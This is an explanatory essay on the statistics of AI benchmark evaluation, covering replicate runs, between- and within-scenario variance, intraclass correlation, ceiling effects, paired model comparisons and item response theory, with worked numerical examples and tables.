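# Replicate Runs and Sample Size in AI Evaluations: Can More Runs Rescue a Benchmark at Its Ceiling?

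## Scenarios, replicates and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that evaluators give to AI models to measure and compare them. Each item is a scenario, which may be an exam question, a programming task or a staged situation in which the evaluator watches how the model behaves. Evaluators often give a model the same scenario several times under the same settings, and each attempt is called a replicate, or run.

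Suppose model A passes 98 of a benchmark's 100 scenarios and model B passes 99. Running every scenario 50 times may or may not show which model is better. It depends on whether the failures are occasional slips that could happen on any scenario, or the same one or two scenarios failing every time. It also depends on what "better" means, since B could be better on these 100 scenarios without being better on the wider range of situations they represent.

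### Why the same model passes once and fails the next time

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so in principle the output isn't random.

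In practice, a model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, changes that order. The same request therefore produces slightly different probabilities at different moments, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the model can pick a different one. In He's test, one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8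 as "New York City".

Software can remove this source of variation. When He used arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the faster of his two deterministic versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source engine for serving models. But most evaluators reach a commercial model through its provider's servers and cannot control how those servers do the arithmetic. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0.

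How much variation remains at temperature 0 depends on the kind of task. *M-GATE* reports that it is confined to the few items on which a model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this at the level of single tokens: numerical differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. These findings are reassuring for short answers, but much less so for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Depending on the agent and the temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Temperature 0 did not lower the standard deviation of the ten scores, a measure of how widely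 they scatter, for any agent. For four of the six agents it was higher than at the usual temperature, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so those increases may be due to chance.

Output length explains how both findings can be true. An agent writes thousands of tokens, so it encounters many near-ties, and an early flip changes everything after it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, gives examples of such choices, including which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field, and whether to retry a failed operation. Tools and timing can add further variation, since a program the agent calls may respond differently from one run to the next.

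Lowering the temperature can make scores steadier, but it also changes what is being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature 0, questions with a chance above one half become certain passes and those below it become certain failures. The average rises to three quarters, even though the model hasn't improved. If the software were fully deterministic, running everything 50 times, as proposed, would give no more information than running it once, because all the runs would be identical.

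### From success probability to power

A model's success probability on a scenario is the chance that it passes on one run. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes a single result as the model's average score over endless repeats of the same question, plus a random remainder. A model with a success probability of 0.9 on a scenario will fail it about one time in ten, and an evaluator cannot tell from a single failed run whether the model usually passes.

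Many success probabilities appear to lie near 0 or 1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. But five passes don't prove that a model will always solve a problem, since a model with a 0.9 chance of success on each run would pass all five 59% of the time.

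The score is the share of scenarios that the model passes or, with several runs, the average of its pass rates on the individual scenarios. Its standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true value that the evaluator is after. For a proportion p from n independent results, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A, with 98 passes in 100, has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and model B, with 99, has one of 1.0. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, and intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. For model A, the interval is 95.3% to 100.7%. A pass rate above 100% is impossible, so the approximation has started to fail this close to the maximum. A Wilson interval, a common alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from about 93% to 99.4% for model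 A. Model B's score of 99% falls inside that interval.

Effect size is the true difference that a comparison is meant to detect, here one percentage point. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. If the true success rates of A and B are 98% and 99%, a test on 100 scenarios with one run each will find a statistically significant difference less than 10% of the time. This estimate uses the usual approximation and treats the two scores as independent. Raising the power to the standard 80% would take about 2,300 independent results per model. Larger differences require far fewer results. Miller gives an example where 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, under somewhat more favourable assumptions.

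Fifty runs of 100 scenarios make 5,000 results per model, more than twice the 2,300 required. But that requirement assumes independent results, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent.

### Three sample sizes and two questions

"Sample size" can mean the number of scenarios (N), the number of runs per scenario (R) or the total number of runs (N times R). People who say they increased N often mean they increased the total, which can be much larger than N. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, 5,000 from each of 12 combinations of model, temperature and surrounding software, but all of them came from the same 500 tasks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, N was 99 and R was 5, so each model produced 495 runs under each of two prompts, and the whole study produced 15,840 runs from the same 99 problems.

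A pollster who asks 100 people the same question 50 times each has still interviewed only 100 people. She knows their opinions very well, but whether that is enough depends on whether she wants to learn about them in particular or about the country.

Evaluators face the same choice. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two options in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of scenarios in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential scenarios similar to those (the scenario population). A single leaderboard percentage can estimate either, and the reader usually cannot tell which one the evaluator meant.

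Suppose the 50 runs show that model A fails scenarios 17 and 64 every time, while model B fails only scenario 17 every time. B almost certainly passes one more scenario than A in the fixed set. But scenario 64 is the only evidence that B is better across the population of scenarios. Another author writing 100 scenarios of the same kind might have included nothing like it, or might have included two that B fails and A passes. The 4,900 additional runs per model make it very certain that scenario 64 separates the models, but they don't provide a second scenario that does.

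The same split appears in real data. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication by Keller and colleagues, the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the choice of scenarios. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Zhou and colleagues calculated the effect of ignoring this distinction and treating all 495 runs as independent results. For the typical model, the resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves. Both errors arise from how the variance of a score divides between scenarios and runs.

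Which of the two questions matters more depends partly on the evaluator's purpose. Anthropic argues that evaluators should care about the average over all possible questions, because they want to measure a skill and not the luck of which questions were chosen. That is persuasive for a claim such as "this model is better at programming". It is less persuasive for a developer who wants to know whether an update has broken any of 100 behaviours that must work. The population of possible questions is also hypothetical. Miller supposes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite pool, but benchmark authors do not choose scenarios that way. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from a programming website, and they concede that treating these as a sample from a larger population is an idealisation. I think the idealisation is usually worth making, because without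 it an evaluator can claim nothing beyond the list. But an interval for the population is useful only to the extent that the list resembles whatever the evaluator wants to know about.

### What people call a ceiling

Strictly, a benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it allows in practice. People who say that two models have "hit the ceiling" may mean any of three situations, and 50 runs per scenario would have a different effect in each. The cases below are invented to keep the differences clear.

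The simplest case is a perfect ceiling, where both models pass every scenario every time, so every success probability is 1. More runs can only add more passes. The models would still be tied after 5,000 runs each, and no number of runs would show which is better. The benchmark may still be useful as a check that nothing has broken.

Scores at a near-ceiling look almost the same as scores at a perfect ceiling, but the success probabilities are slightly below 1. Suppose model A has a success probability of 0.98 on every scenario and model B has 0.99. Over 5,000 runs each, A will fail about 100 times and B about 50 times, a gap roughly four times its standard error. The person who proposed the 50 runs is right in this case, because replicates reveal a real difference that one run per scenario was too coarse to show. With only one run per scenario, a model with a success probability of 0.995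 on every scenario will score 100 out of 100 about 61% of the time, and an evaluator who stops there will mistake a near-ceiling for a perfect one.

The total number of failures alone does not identify a near-ceiling, though. A model that always passes 98 scenarios and always fails the other two will also record 100 failures in 5,000 runs. Occasional slips would scatter across the whole set at about one per scenario, whereas this model's failures all fall on two scenarios, 50 on each. Its 49 extra runs of each scenario add almost nothing to what the first run showed. An evaluator who runs each scenario 50 times should therefore publish the results for each scenario, since the overall percentage hides how the failures are distributed, which is the one thing the extra runs could reveal.

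Those two stubborn scenarios may themselves be faulty. The answer key may be wrong, the automatic grader may reject correct solutions, or the task may leave out information that a solver needs. Such faults lower the benchmark's ceiling, so scores converge below 100% and the remaining gap doesn't measure the models' ability. If two of the 100 keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98. Model B, which scored 99, must have reproduced one of the errors, by luck or because it had seen the key, so ranking it above the model with 98 gets the order backwards. Running the scenarios 50 times would only reproduce that wrong order more precisely. Repeated runs can help find faulty scenarios, since one that every strong model fails on every run is worth checking. But a sound scenario that is too hard for present models produces the same pattern, so somebody has to read the scenario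 to find out whether it is broken or just hard.

Because nobody knows in advance how many scenarios are faulty, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the ceiling is 100%. It uses the best score that any model has reached as a stand-in. The paper studies saturation, roughly the state in which leading models score near the ceiling and cannot be reliably told apart. In stagnation, by contrast, the top models are indistinguishable but need not be near the ceiling. A cluster of leading models at 40% may mean that today's systems share a weakness, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of the field, instead defines saturation by the loss of discriminating range, which it places "often but not always near a scale ceiling".

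The same applies at the floor. Two models that pass one and two of 100 very difficult scenarios are as hard to separate as two that pass 98 and 99, because the standard error formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p. Success probabilities may be exactly 0 or slightly above it. A lenient grader, or a multiple-choice format in which one guess in four is right, can keep the floor well above zero, just as a wrong answer key keeps the ceiling below 100%. In safety testing, whether a model is near the floor or the ceiling often depends on what the evaluator counts. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs is near the floor if the evaluator counts misbehaviour and near the ceiling if the evaluator counts good conduct.

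## What repetition can and cannot average away

A benchmark score can differ from the true value because the model had lucky or unlucky runs, or because the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy or hard scenarios. Repeating every scenario reduces the first kind of error but not the second. The variance of the score (the square of its standard error) can be split between these two sources, and the split determines how much extra runs can help.

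### Building the variance from a single run

One run of a scenario scores 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of that score is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because every run then gives the same result.

The average of R independent runs of that scenario has variance p(1 − p)/R. If the model passes the scenario 90% of the time, the variance is 0.09 with one run and 0.009 with ten.

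Now suppose the evaluator draws the scenario at random from the scenario population. Across that population, the variance of the success probability p is the between-scenario variance, b, and the average of p(1 − p) is the within-scenario variance, w. By the law of total variance, the pass rate on a randomly drawn scenario has a variance of b + w/R.

The benchmark score is the average of N such pass rates. If the evaluator draws the scenarios independently, averaging divides the variance by N:

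Var(score) = (b + w/R)/N

Adding scenarios reduces the whole variance in this formula, while adding runs reduces only the w/R term. As R grows without bound, w/R goes to zero and the variance approaches b/N. The evaluator then knows the model's exact success probability on each of the N scenarios, but still has to estimate its performance on all other scenarios from those N.

In some tests, an evaluator can reach that point without any repetition. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score for that question. This removes w entirely, as infinitely many runs would, and leaves b/N.

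Miller's paper brought this decomposition to the evaluation of language models, but the mathematics is much older. Zhou and colleagues, citing Robert Brennan's 2001 book on the subject, identify it as a simple case of generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological measurement that splits the variance of test scores by source. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derives the same formula from a two-stage model in which each question has a randomly drawn success probability and the language model answers correctly with that probability. Here too, the between-question part of the variance does not depend on the number of answers per question.

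Miller works through an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1/12 and w is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

On any benchmark, averaging R runs removes 1 − 1/R of the variance that repetition can remove. Two runs remove half of it, ten remove 90% and fifty remove 98%. Going from ten runs to fifty therefore removes only another 8% of that variance, which may itself be small. Miller advises against adding more runs once w/R is much smaller than b.

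The formula assumes two kinds of independence. Runs of the same scenario must be independent once the scenario is chosen, and Zhou and colleagues point out that caching on a provider's servers, or a gradual change in how those servers behave, would violate this. The scenarios must also be independent of one another, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For Anthropic models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for questions that came from the same passage. One would expect a standard error of 1.34 points from roughly 1,000 independent questions.

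MGSM, which presents 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, is even closer to repetition. The same correction raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A translated problem falls between a replicate and a new scenario, and anyone who enlarges a benchmark by paraphrasing its existing items should expect the correction to raise the standard error similarly.

### How much the extra runs are worth

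The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-scenario share of the variance of single runs:

ICC = b/(b + w)

The ICC is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The result of the first run perfectly predicts the results of the others when the ICC is 1, and doesn't help predict them when it is 0.

Rearranging the variance formula with the ICC gives

Var(score) = (b + w)/(NR) × [1 + (R − 1) × ICC]

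The fraction in front is the variance that the score would have if all NR runs were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which the real variance exceeds it. Dividing R by the design effect gives the effective number of runs per scenario, meaning the number of independent results to which R replicates are equivalent:

Effective runs = R/(1 + (R − 1) × ICC)

When R is large, the 1s in the denominator hardly matter and the expression approaches 1/ICC. This repetition limit is the largest factor by which adding runs can cut the variance. Zhou and colleagues call it the variance ceiling and write it in the equivalent form 1 + w/b.

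| ICC | 5 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs | Repetition limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an ICC of 0.5, fifty runs of 100 scenarios produce 5,000 results that carry as much information about the population as 196 independent ones. Telling a 98% model from a 99% model took about 2,300 independent results. Repetition can at most halve the variance at this ICC, and because a confidence interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, the interval can become at most 29% narrower compared with a single run.

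Zhang and colleagues generated 50 answers to every question on four benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored about 95% on a set of 1,319 school maths problems, with a standard error of 0.56 points using one deterministic answer per question and 0.45 using 50 random ones. If the 50 results for each question had been independent, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.08. Among the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the standard error fell most for a smaller model, Ministral 8B, on a test of multi-step reasoning, where it halved from 1.82 to 0.91. Published ICCs for single models vary considerably, and they are high on the one programming benchmark where Zhou and colleagues measured them.

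An evaluator needs at least two runs per scenario to estimate an ICC. To estimate w, Zhou and colleagues multiply each scenario's observed pass rate by one minus itself and by R/(R − 1), then average the results over the scenarios. To estimate b, they subtract w/R from the variance of the observed pass rates. This corrects for the chance differences that appear between pass rates from a few runs even when the true probabilities are equal. If every scenario has a success probability of 0.96 and the evaluator runs each one twice, most will have a pass rate of 100% and a few will have 50%. Without the correction, the estimate of b would count this chance variation as differences in difficulty.

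Leaving out this correction can cause a large error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this error on a set of maths problems with about 1,000 answers per model and question, enough to treat the true variances as known. With only five answers per question, the uncorrected estimates for pairs of models had a relative error of around 70%, even when he resampled the problems to make a set of 2,000. More scenarios cannot fix this, because the estimate is off in the same direction on every one.

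Many evaluators simply run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores. That spread measures only w, so the error bar leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for agents, for this reason. Total scores also give a noisier estimate of w than the results for each question do. In a simulation Wang describes, with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times as large when it used only the totals. The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated from ten total scores have both weaknesses, although their data could support better estimates.

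Lowering the temperature can increase the variance that repetition cannot remove. When Miller rounds evenly spread success probabilities to 0 or 1, as temperature 0 does on a true/false test, the within-question variance w falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-question variance b rises from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get a steadier score therefore gets a less precise population estimate than many runs at the usual temperature could give. Wang found something similar when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Differences between questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and run-to-run variation dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

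### Two benchmarks that both score 96%

When every result is a pass or a fail, b + w equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success probability. The score therefore fixes the total variance of a single run, but not how that variance divides between b and w. Two invented sets of 100 scenarios show how much the split can differ.

In set A, the model always passes 96 scenarios and always fails the other four. In set B, it passes each scenario 96% of the time. Both sets average 96%, and in both b + w is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384. This variance is all between scenarios in set A, so the ICC is 1, and all within scenarios in set B, so the ICC is 0.

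With one run per scenario, the standard error for the scenario population is √(0.0384/100), or 1.96 percentage points, in either case. If set B happens to produce four failures, the two sets' results look alike. A second run is usually enough to tell them apart, because each failed scenario in set B has only a 4% chance of failing again.

With ten runs per scenario, the standard error stays at 1.96 points for set A but falls to √(0.0384/1,000), or 0.62 points, for set B. Real benchmarks lie somewhere between these two, so the table adds a set C, in which the model always passes 92 scenarios and passes the other eight half the time, again averaging 96%.

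| Set | ICC | Population, 1 run | Population, 10 runs | Fixed set, 1 run | Fixed set, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.96 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.48 | 1.96 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 0.45 |

For the fixed set, the choice of scenarios adds no error, so b drops out and the variance is w/(NR), where w is averaged over the 100 scenarios in the set. Each doubling of R halves the variance, no matter how large R already is.

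For set A, the standard error is 1.96 points for the population of scenarios and zero for the fixed set. Replicates don't help with either estimate. One run of each scenario already gives the exact answer for the fixed set, and more runs of the same scenarios add no information about the population. In set B, both questions have the same answer because all scenarios are equally hard, so a different hundred scenarios would do just as well. Set C is the only one where the value of replicates depends on the question. Ten runs cut the standard error by more than two thirds for the fixed set but by only 27% for the population.

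Wang thinks the fixed set is rarely what matters. He makes exceptions for a driving theory test whose questions are public and for important unsolved problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. He leaves out the developer with 100 behaviours that must work, but he is right about most published leaderboards.

Pooling all 1,000 runs from set A as if they were independent would give a standard error of 0.62 points, which is wrong for both purposes. To get the population figure right, Miller averages each scenario's runs and then calculates the standard error from the N averages. This works for any R and needs no estimate of the ICC.

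### When two models share their difficulties

Most benchmark users want to compare models, and the balance between b and w can be very different for that purpose. When two models attempt the same scenarios, a paired comparison averages the per-scenario differences between their pass rates. If a scenario is hard for both models, that difficulty cancels out in the difference.

Write d for the variance, from scenario to scenario, of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. Then, with R runs of each scenario by each model,

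Var(score difference) = (d + (w₁ + w₂)/R)/N

where w₁ and w₂ are the within-scenario variances of the two models. The run-to-run parts add up because a lucky run by one model has no bearing on the luck of the other. The scenario part is

d = b₁ + b₂ − 2 × covariance

and the covariance is large when both models find the same scenarios hard. Pairing can therefore make d very small, but it does nothing to w₁ and w₂. Once it has removed most of the variation between scenarios, run-to-run variation makes up most of what remains, and repetition can remove that.

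Suppose two models each score about 96% on 100 scenarios with an ICC of 0.75, so b is 0.0288 and w is 0.0096 for each, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across scenarios. For either model alone, ten runs per scenario reduce the standard error from 1.96 to 1.73 points, and the repetition limit is 1.33. For the difference between the models, d is 0.00576 and w₁ + w₂ is 0.0192. Ten runs reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.58 to 0.88 points, or by 45%, and the repetition limit is 4.33. An evaluator who looked only at the single-model ICC would therefore underestimate how much repetition improves the comparison.

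If the gap between the two models' success probabilities were the same on every scenario, d would be zero and more runs could reduce the variance of the difference between their scores without limit. Wang proposes a similar idealised model for related systems. In it, the success probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) whose mean is the model's score and whose shape puts most scenarios near 0 or 1. Each model alone then has an ICC of one half, so unlimited runs could at best halve the variance of its score. But the two models share each scenario's success probability, so the variance of their difference comes entirely from the runs.

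Wang tested how far real models depart from this ideal, using results from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. He found that in paired comparisons, the variation between runs usually exceeds the variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to runs. He illustrates the practical effect with two typical models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

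| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2–4 points |

Combining the two improvements helps much more because either one alone leaves the other source of variance in place. In another example, Wang compared two ways of training a coding model, both starting from the same checkpoint. With one prediction per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. Successive checkpoints are slightly different models, so these are not strictly replicates, but the averaging works the same way.

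Wang's result seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that models passed all or none of their five runs on about four fifths of the problems. Much of the disagreement arises because Zhou and colleagues mostly analyze the score of a single model, where shared difficulty still counts in full. Temperature also matters, since they set it to 0.3 for most models, while Wang found that run-to-run variation dominated mainly at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. Wang examined only tests that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and did not account for related questions, such as those about the same reading passage. His finding is a good reason to run a small repeated pilot before comparing two similar models, but it doesn't establish what that pilot will find on a safety test or a staged scenario.

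Miller's formula for planning a paired comparison shows the same effect on the smallest difference that a test can detect with 80% power. In his example, with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, going from one run per question to ten lowers this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. However, he uses 1/9 for d, the variance of the difference between the models' success probabilities. It should be 1/12, because each model's probabilities have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. With the correct value, the smallest detectable difference falls from about 12.9 to 6.8 points, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 727 questions instead of his estimate of 969. His general formulas are unaffected.

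A difference that becomes detectable through averaging may still be too small to matter. Wang imagines two models with success probabilities of 60% and 61% on each of 100 true/false questions. With enough runs, an evaluator can be confident that the second is better. But if users ask each model the same question many times and take the majority answer, both will be right almost every time. An evaluator can't use a significance test to decide whether the one-point gap is worth measuring, because that depends on whether users will see a single answer or the majority answer.

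### What psychologists learned from fixed stimuli

Experimental psychologists faced the same problem in language experiments, where a sample of participants typically responds to a sample of words and the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about language in general. The standard analysis allowed for chance in the choice of participants but treated the words as fixed, as if no others existed. With enough participants, a peculiarity of the chosen words could then be mistaken for a fact about the language.

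Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), although R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes that Coleman had raised the problem in 1964. Clark proposed test statistics that account for both sources of chance, so that a significant result supports a claim about new words as well as new people. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) used simulated experiments to show that tests allowing for chance in only the participants, or only the words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. With an intended rate of 5%, that means finding an effect at least half the time when there is none. The corrected tests were very conservative when the words differed little from one another. Set B is the benchmark equivalent of that case, because allowing for differences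 between its scenarios guards against a problem it doesn't have.

The result most relevant to repeated runs comes from Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, which works out the power of experiments that sample both participants and stimuli. When every participant responds to the same stimuli, adding participants usually raises power only to a maximum below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and may be low.

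Scenarios correspond to the stimuli in these experiments and runs to the participants, and the paired formula produces the same levelling off. If one of the two models discussed earlier, with an ICC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.9, is truly one percentage point better, then by the usual approximation a test with 100 scenarios has about a 10% chance of detecting the difference with one run per scenario, 21% with ten runs and 25% with fifty. Infinitely many runs would give 26%. Four hundred scenarios with one run each would give 24%, almost the same as fifty runs of the original hundred, using 400 runs per model instead of 5,000. The 300 new scenarios might still cost more than the 4,600 runs they save, because somebody has to write and check them.

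Rouder and Haaf (2018), in *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, compared testing more people with giving each person more trials. Testing more people gave the greatest power. The people correspond to a benchmark's scenarios, because they are the sample from which the researcher generalises, and the trials correspond to runs.

AI evaluators have an advantage over psychologists in measuring repeated responses. Wang points out that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, so a psychologist who shows someone the same word twice does not get two independent responses. A language model can start afresh on every run, so evaluators can measure w directly, whereas psychologists usually have to separate it from the effects of learning and fatigue. Evaluators can then tell whether their benchmark is more like set A or set B.

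Treating the stimuli as fixed is not always a fallacy. R-bloggers describes situations where the problem does not arise and others where the right approach is debatable. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, argued that researchers had often misunderstood both Clark's problem and his solution. The mistake is making a claim about all words, or all scenarios, with an error bar that covers only the ones in the test.

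The same reasoning applies to replications. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argued that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli as well as new participants, and that it often needs more stimuli than the original had. A second laboratory that reruns the same 100 scenarios can confirm that the first recorded its results correctly, but if four of those scenarios happen to suit one model unusually well, the second laboratory will find that model ahead too.

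## Why a score near the maximum loses information

Whether a test can separate two models depends on the size of the difference between them and on the noise, both of which shrink near the top of the scale. The variance of a single run, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 for a model that passes half the time to about 0.01 for one that passes 99% of the time. A benchmark therefore measures percentage-point differences most precisely when models score near its maximum. Telling 98% from 99% takes only about 2,300 independent runs per model, compared with about 39,000 for telling 50% from 51%. But a better model has less room to score higher, and as scores rise, the gap between two models shrinks faster than the noise.

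### When both models pass everything

If two models answer every question in a fixed set correctly every time, the difference between their scores is exactly zero, and more runs only make that zero more certain, however much the models would differ on harder work. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking got every question right on an official American law school admission test, and that DeepSeek-R1 matched it under two other test conditions. But the test had only 77 questions, and a model with a 99% chance of getting each one right would get a perfect score in 46% of attempts, so repeating the test might still reveal a difference between the two models.

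A benchmark can lose the ability to distinguish models before scores reach 100%. The LSAT paper compares models with McNemar's exact test, which excludes questions that both models got right or both got wrong and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. If the models differ on five questions and the same model gets all five right, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six such questions, it is 0.031. A model must therefore get at least six questions right that the other got wrong, even if the reverse never happens, to be significantly ahead at the 5% level.

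So no model, however capable, can significantly beat one that failed five or fewer questions in a single pass. On the 77-question test, that includes every model that scored at least 72, or 93.5%. The limit of five failures doesn't depend on the length of the test, so on a 1,000-question benchmark the corresponding score is 99.5%.

### How many runs a small gap needs

Below a perfect ceiling, there is a difference for extra runs to find. To detect it with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each model needs approximately

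n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the margin by which the true difference must exceed that threshold, in standard errors, for the test to succeed 80% of the time. Miller's planning formula for paired comparisons reduces to this one when each model answers every question once and has the same success probability on every question.

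| Weaker model | Stronger model | Runs per model | Expected failures by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 192 |
| 98% | 99% | about 2,300 | 46 |
| 99.8% | 99.9% | about 23,500 | 47 |

In the last two rows, the stronger model fails half as often as the weaker one. The number of runs differs by a factor of ten between the rows, but the number of failures is almost the same. Near the ceiling, the evidence comes almost entirely from failures. An evaluator needs to see about 47 failures from the weaker model to establish that the stronger one fails half as often, and this takes more runs when failures are rarer. If the weaker model passes half the time, failures are common, and an evaluator could detect a halving of the failure rate, to a score of 75%, with 55 runs per model.

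Pairing reduces the number of scenarios a comparison needs, but it doesn't change this pattern. Wang's rule of thumb, which holds on many benchmarks, is that with one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference between two models is about p(1 − p). This is the same as the variance of one model's own result, and about half the variance of an unpaired difference. An evaluator who can add new scenarios and run each one once therefore needs about half as many as the formula gives, whether the models score 50% or 99%.

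### Ability, difficulty and information

A gap of ten points at 50% and a gap of one point at 98% may not represent equal differences in ability, so the table does not isolate the effect of the ceiling. Item response theory provides a scale for a fairer comparison. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and it treats the chance of success on a test item as depending on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version of it to language models:

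p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a is 1, then θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). This is the logit scale, on which 50% is 0, 99% is about 4.6, and 100% is infinite.

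The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Its slope is a × p(1 − p), so a small gap g in ability produces a difference in pass rates of about g × a × p(1 − p). Squaring the difference and dividing by the variance of a single run gives g² × a² × p(1 − p). The part of this that belongs to the item is its information:

I = a² × p(1 − p)

The number of runs needed to detect a small gap in ability is inversely proportional to the information, a²p(1 − p). Information increases with p(1 − p), even though p(1 − p) is also the variance of the noise, because the difference between the models contains p(1 − p) too. Squaring that difference and dividing by the variance leaves one factor of p(1 − p). Information is greatest when ability equals difficulty, where it is a²/4, and falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%.

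The next table applies the sample-size formula to two models that are always 0.5 logits apart.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 254 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 862 |
| 99% | 99.39% | 0.39 | about 8,200 |
| 99.9% | 99.94% | 0.04 | about 81,500 |

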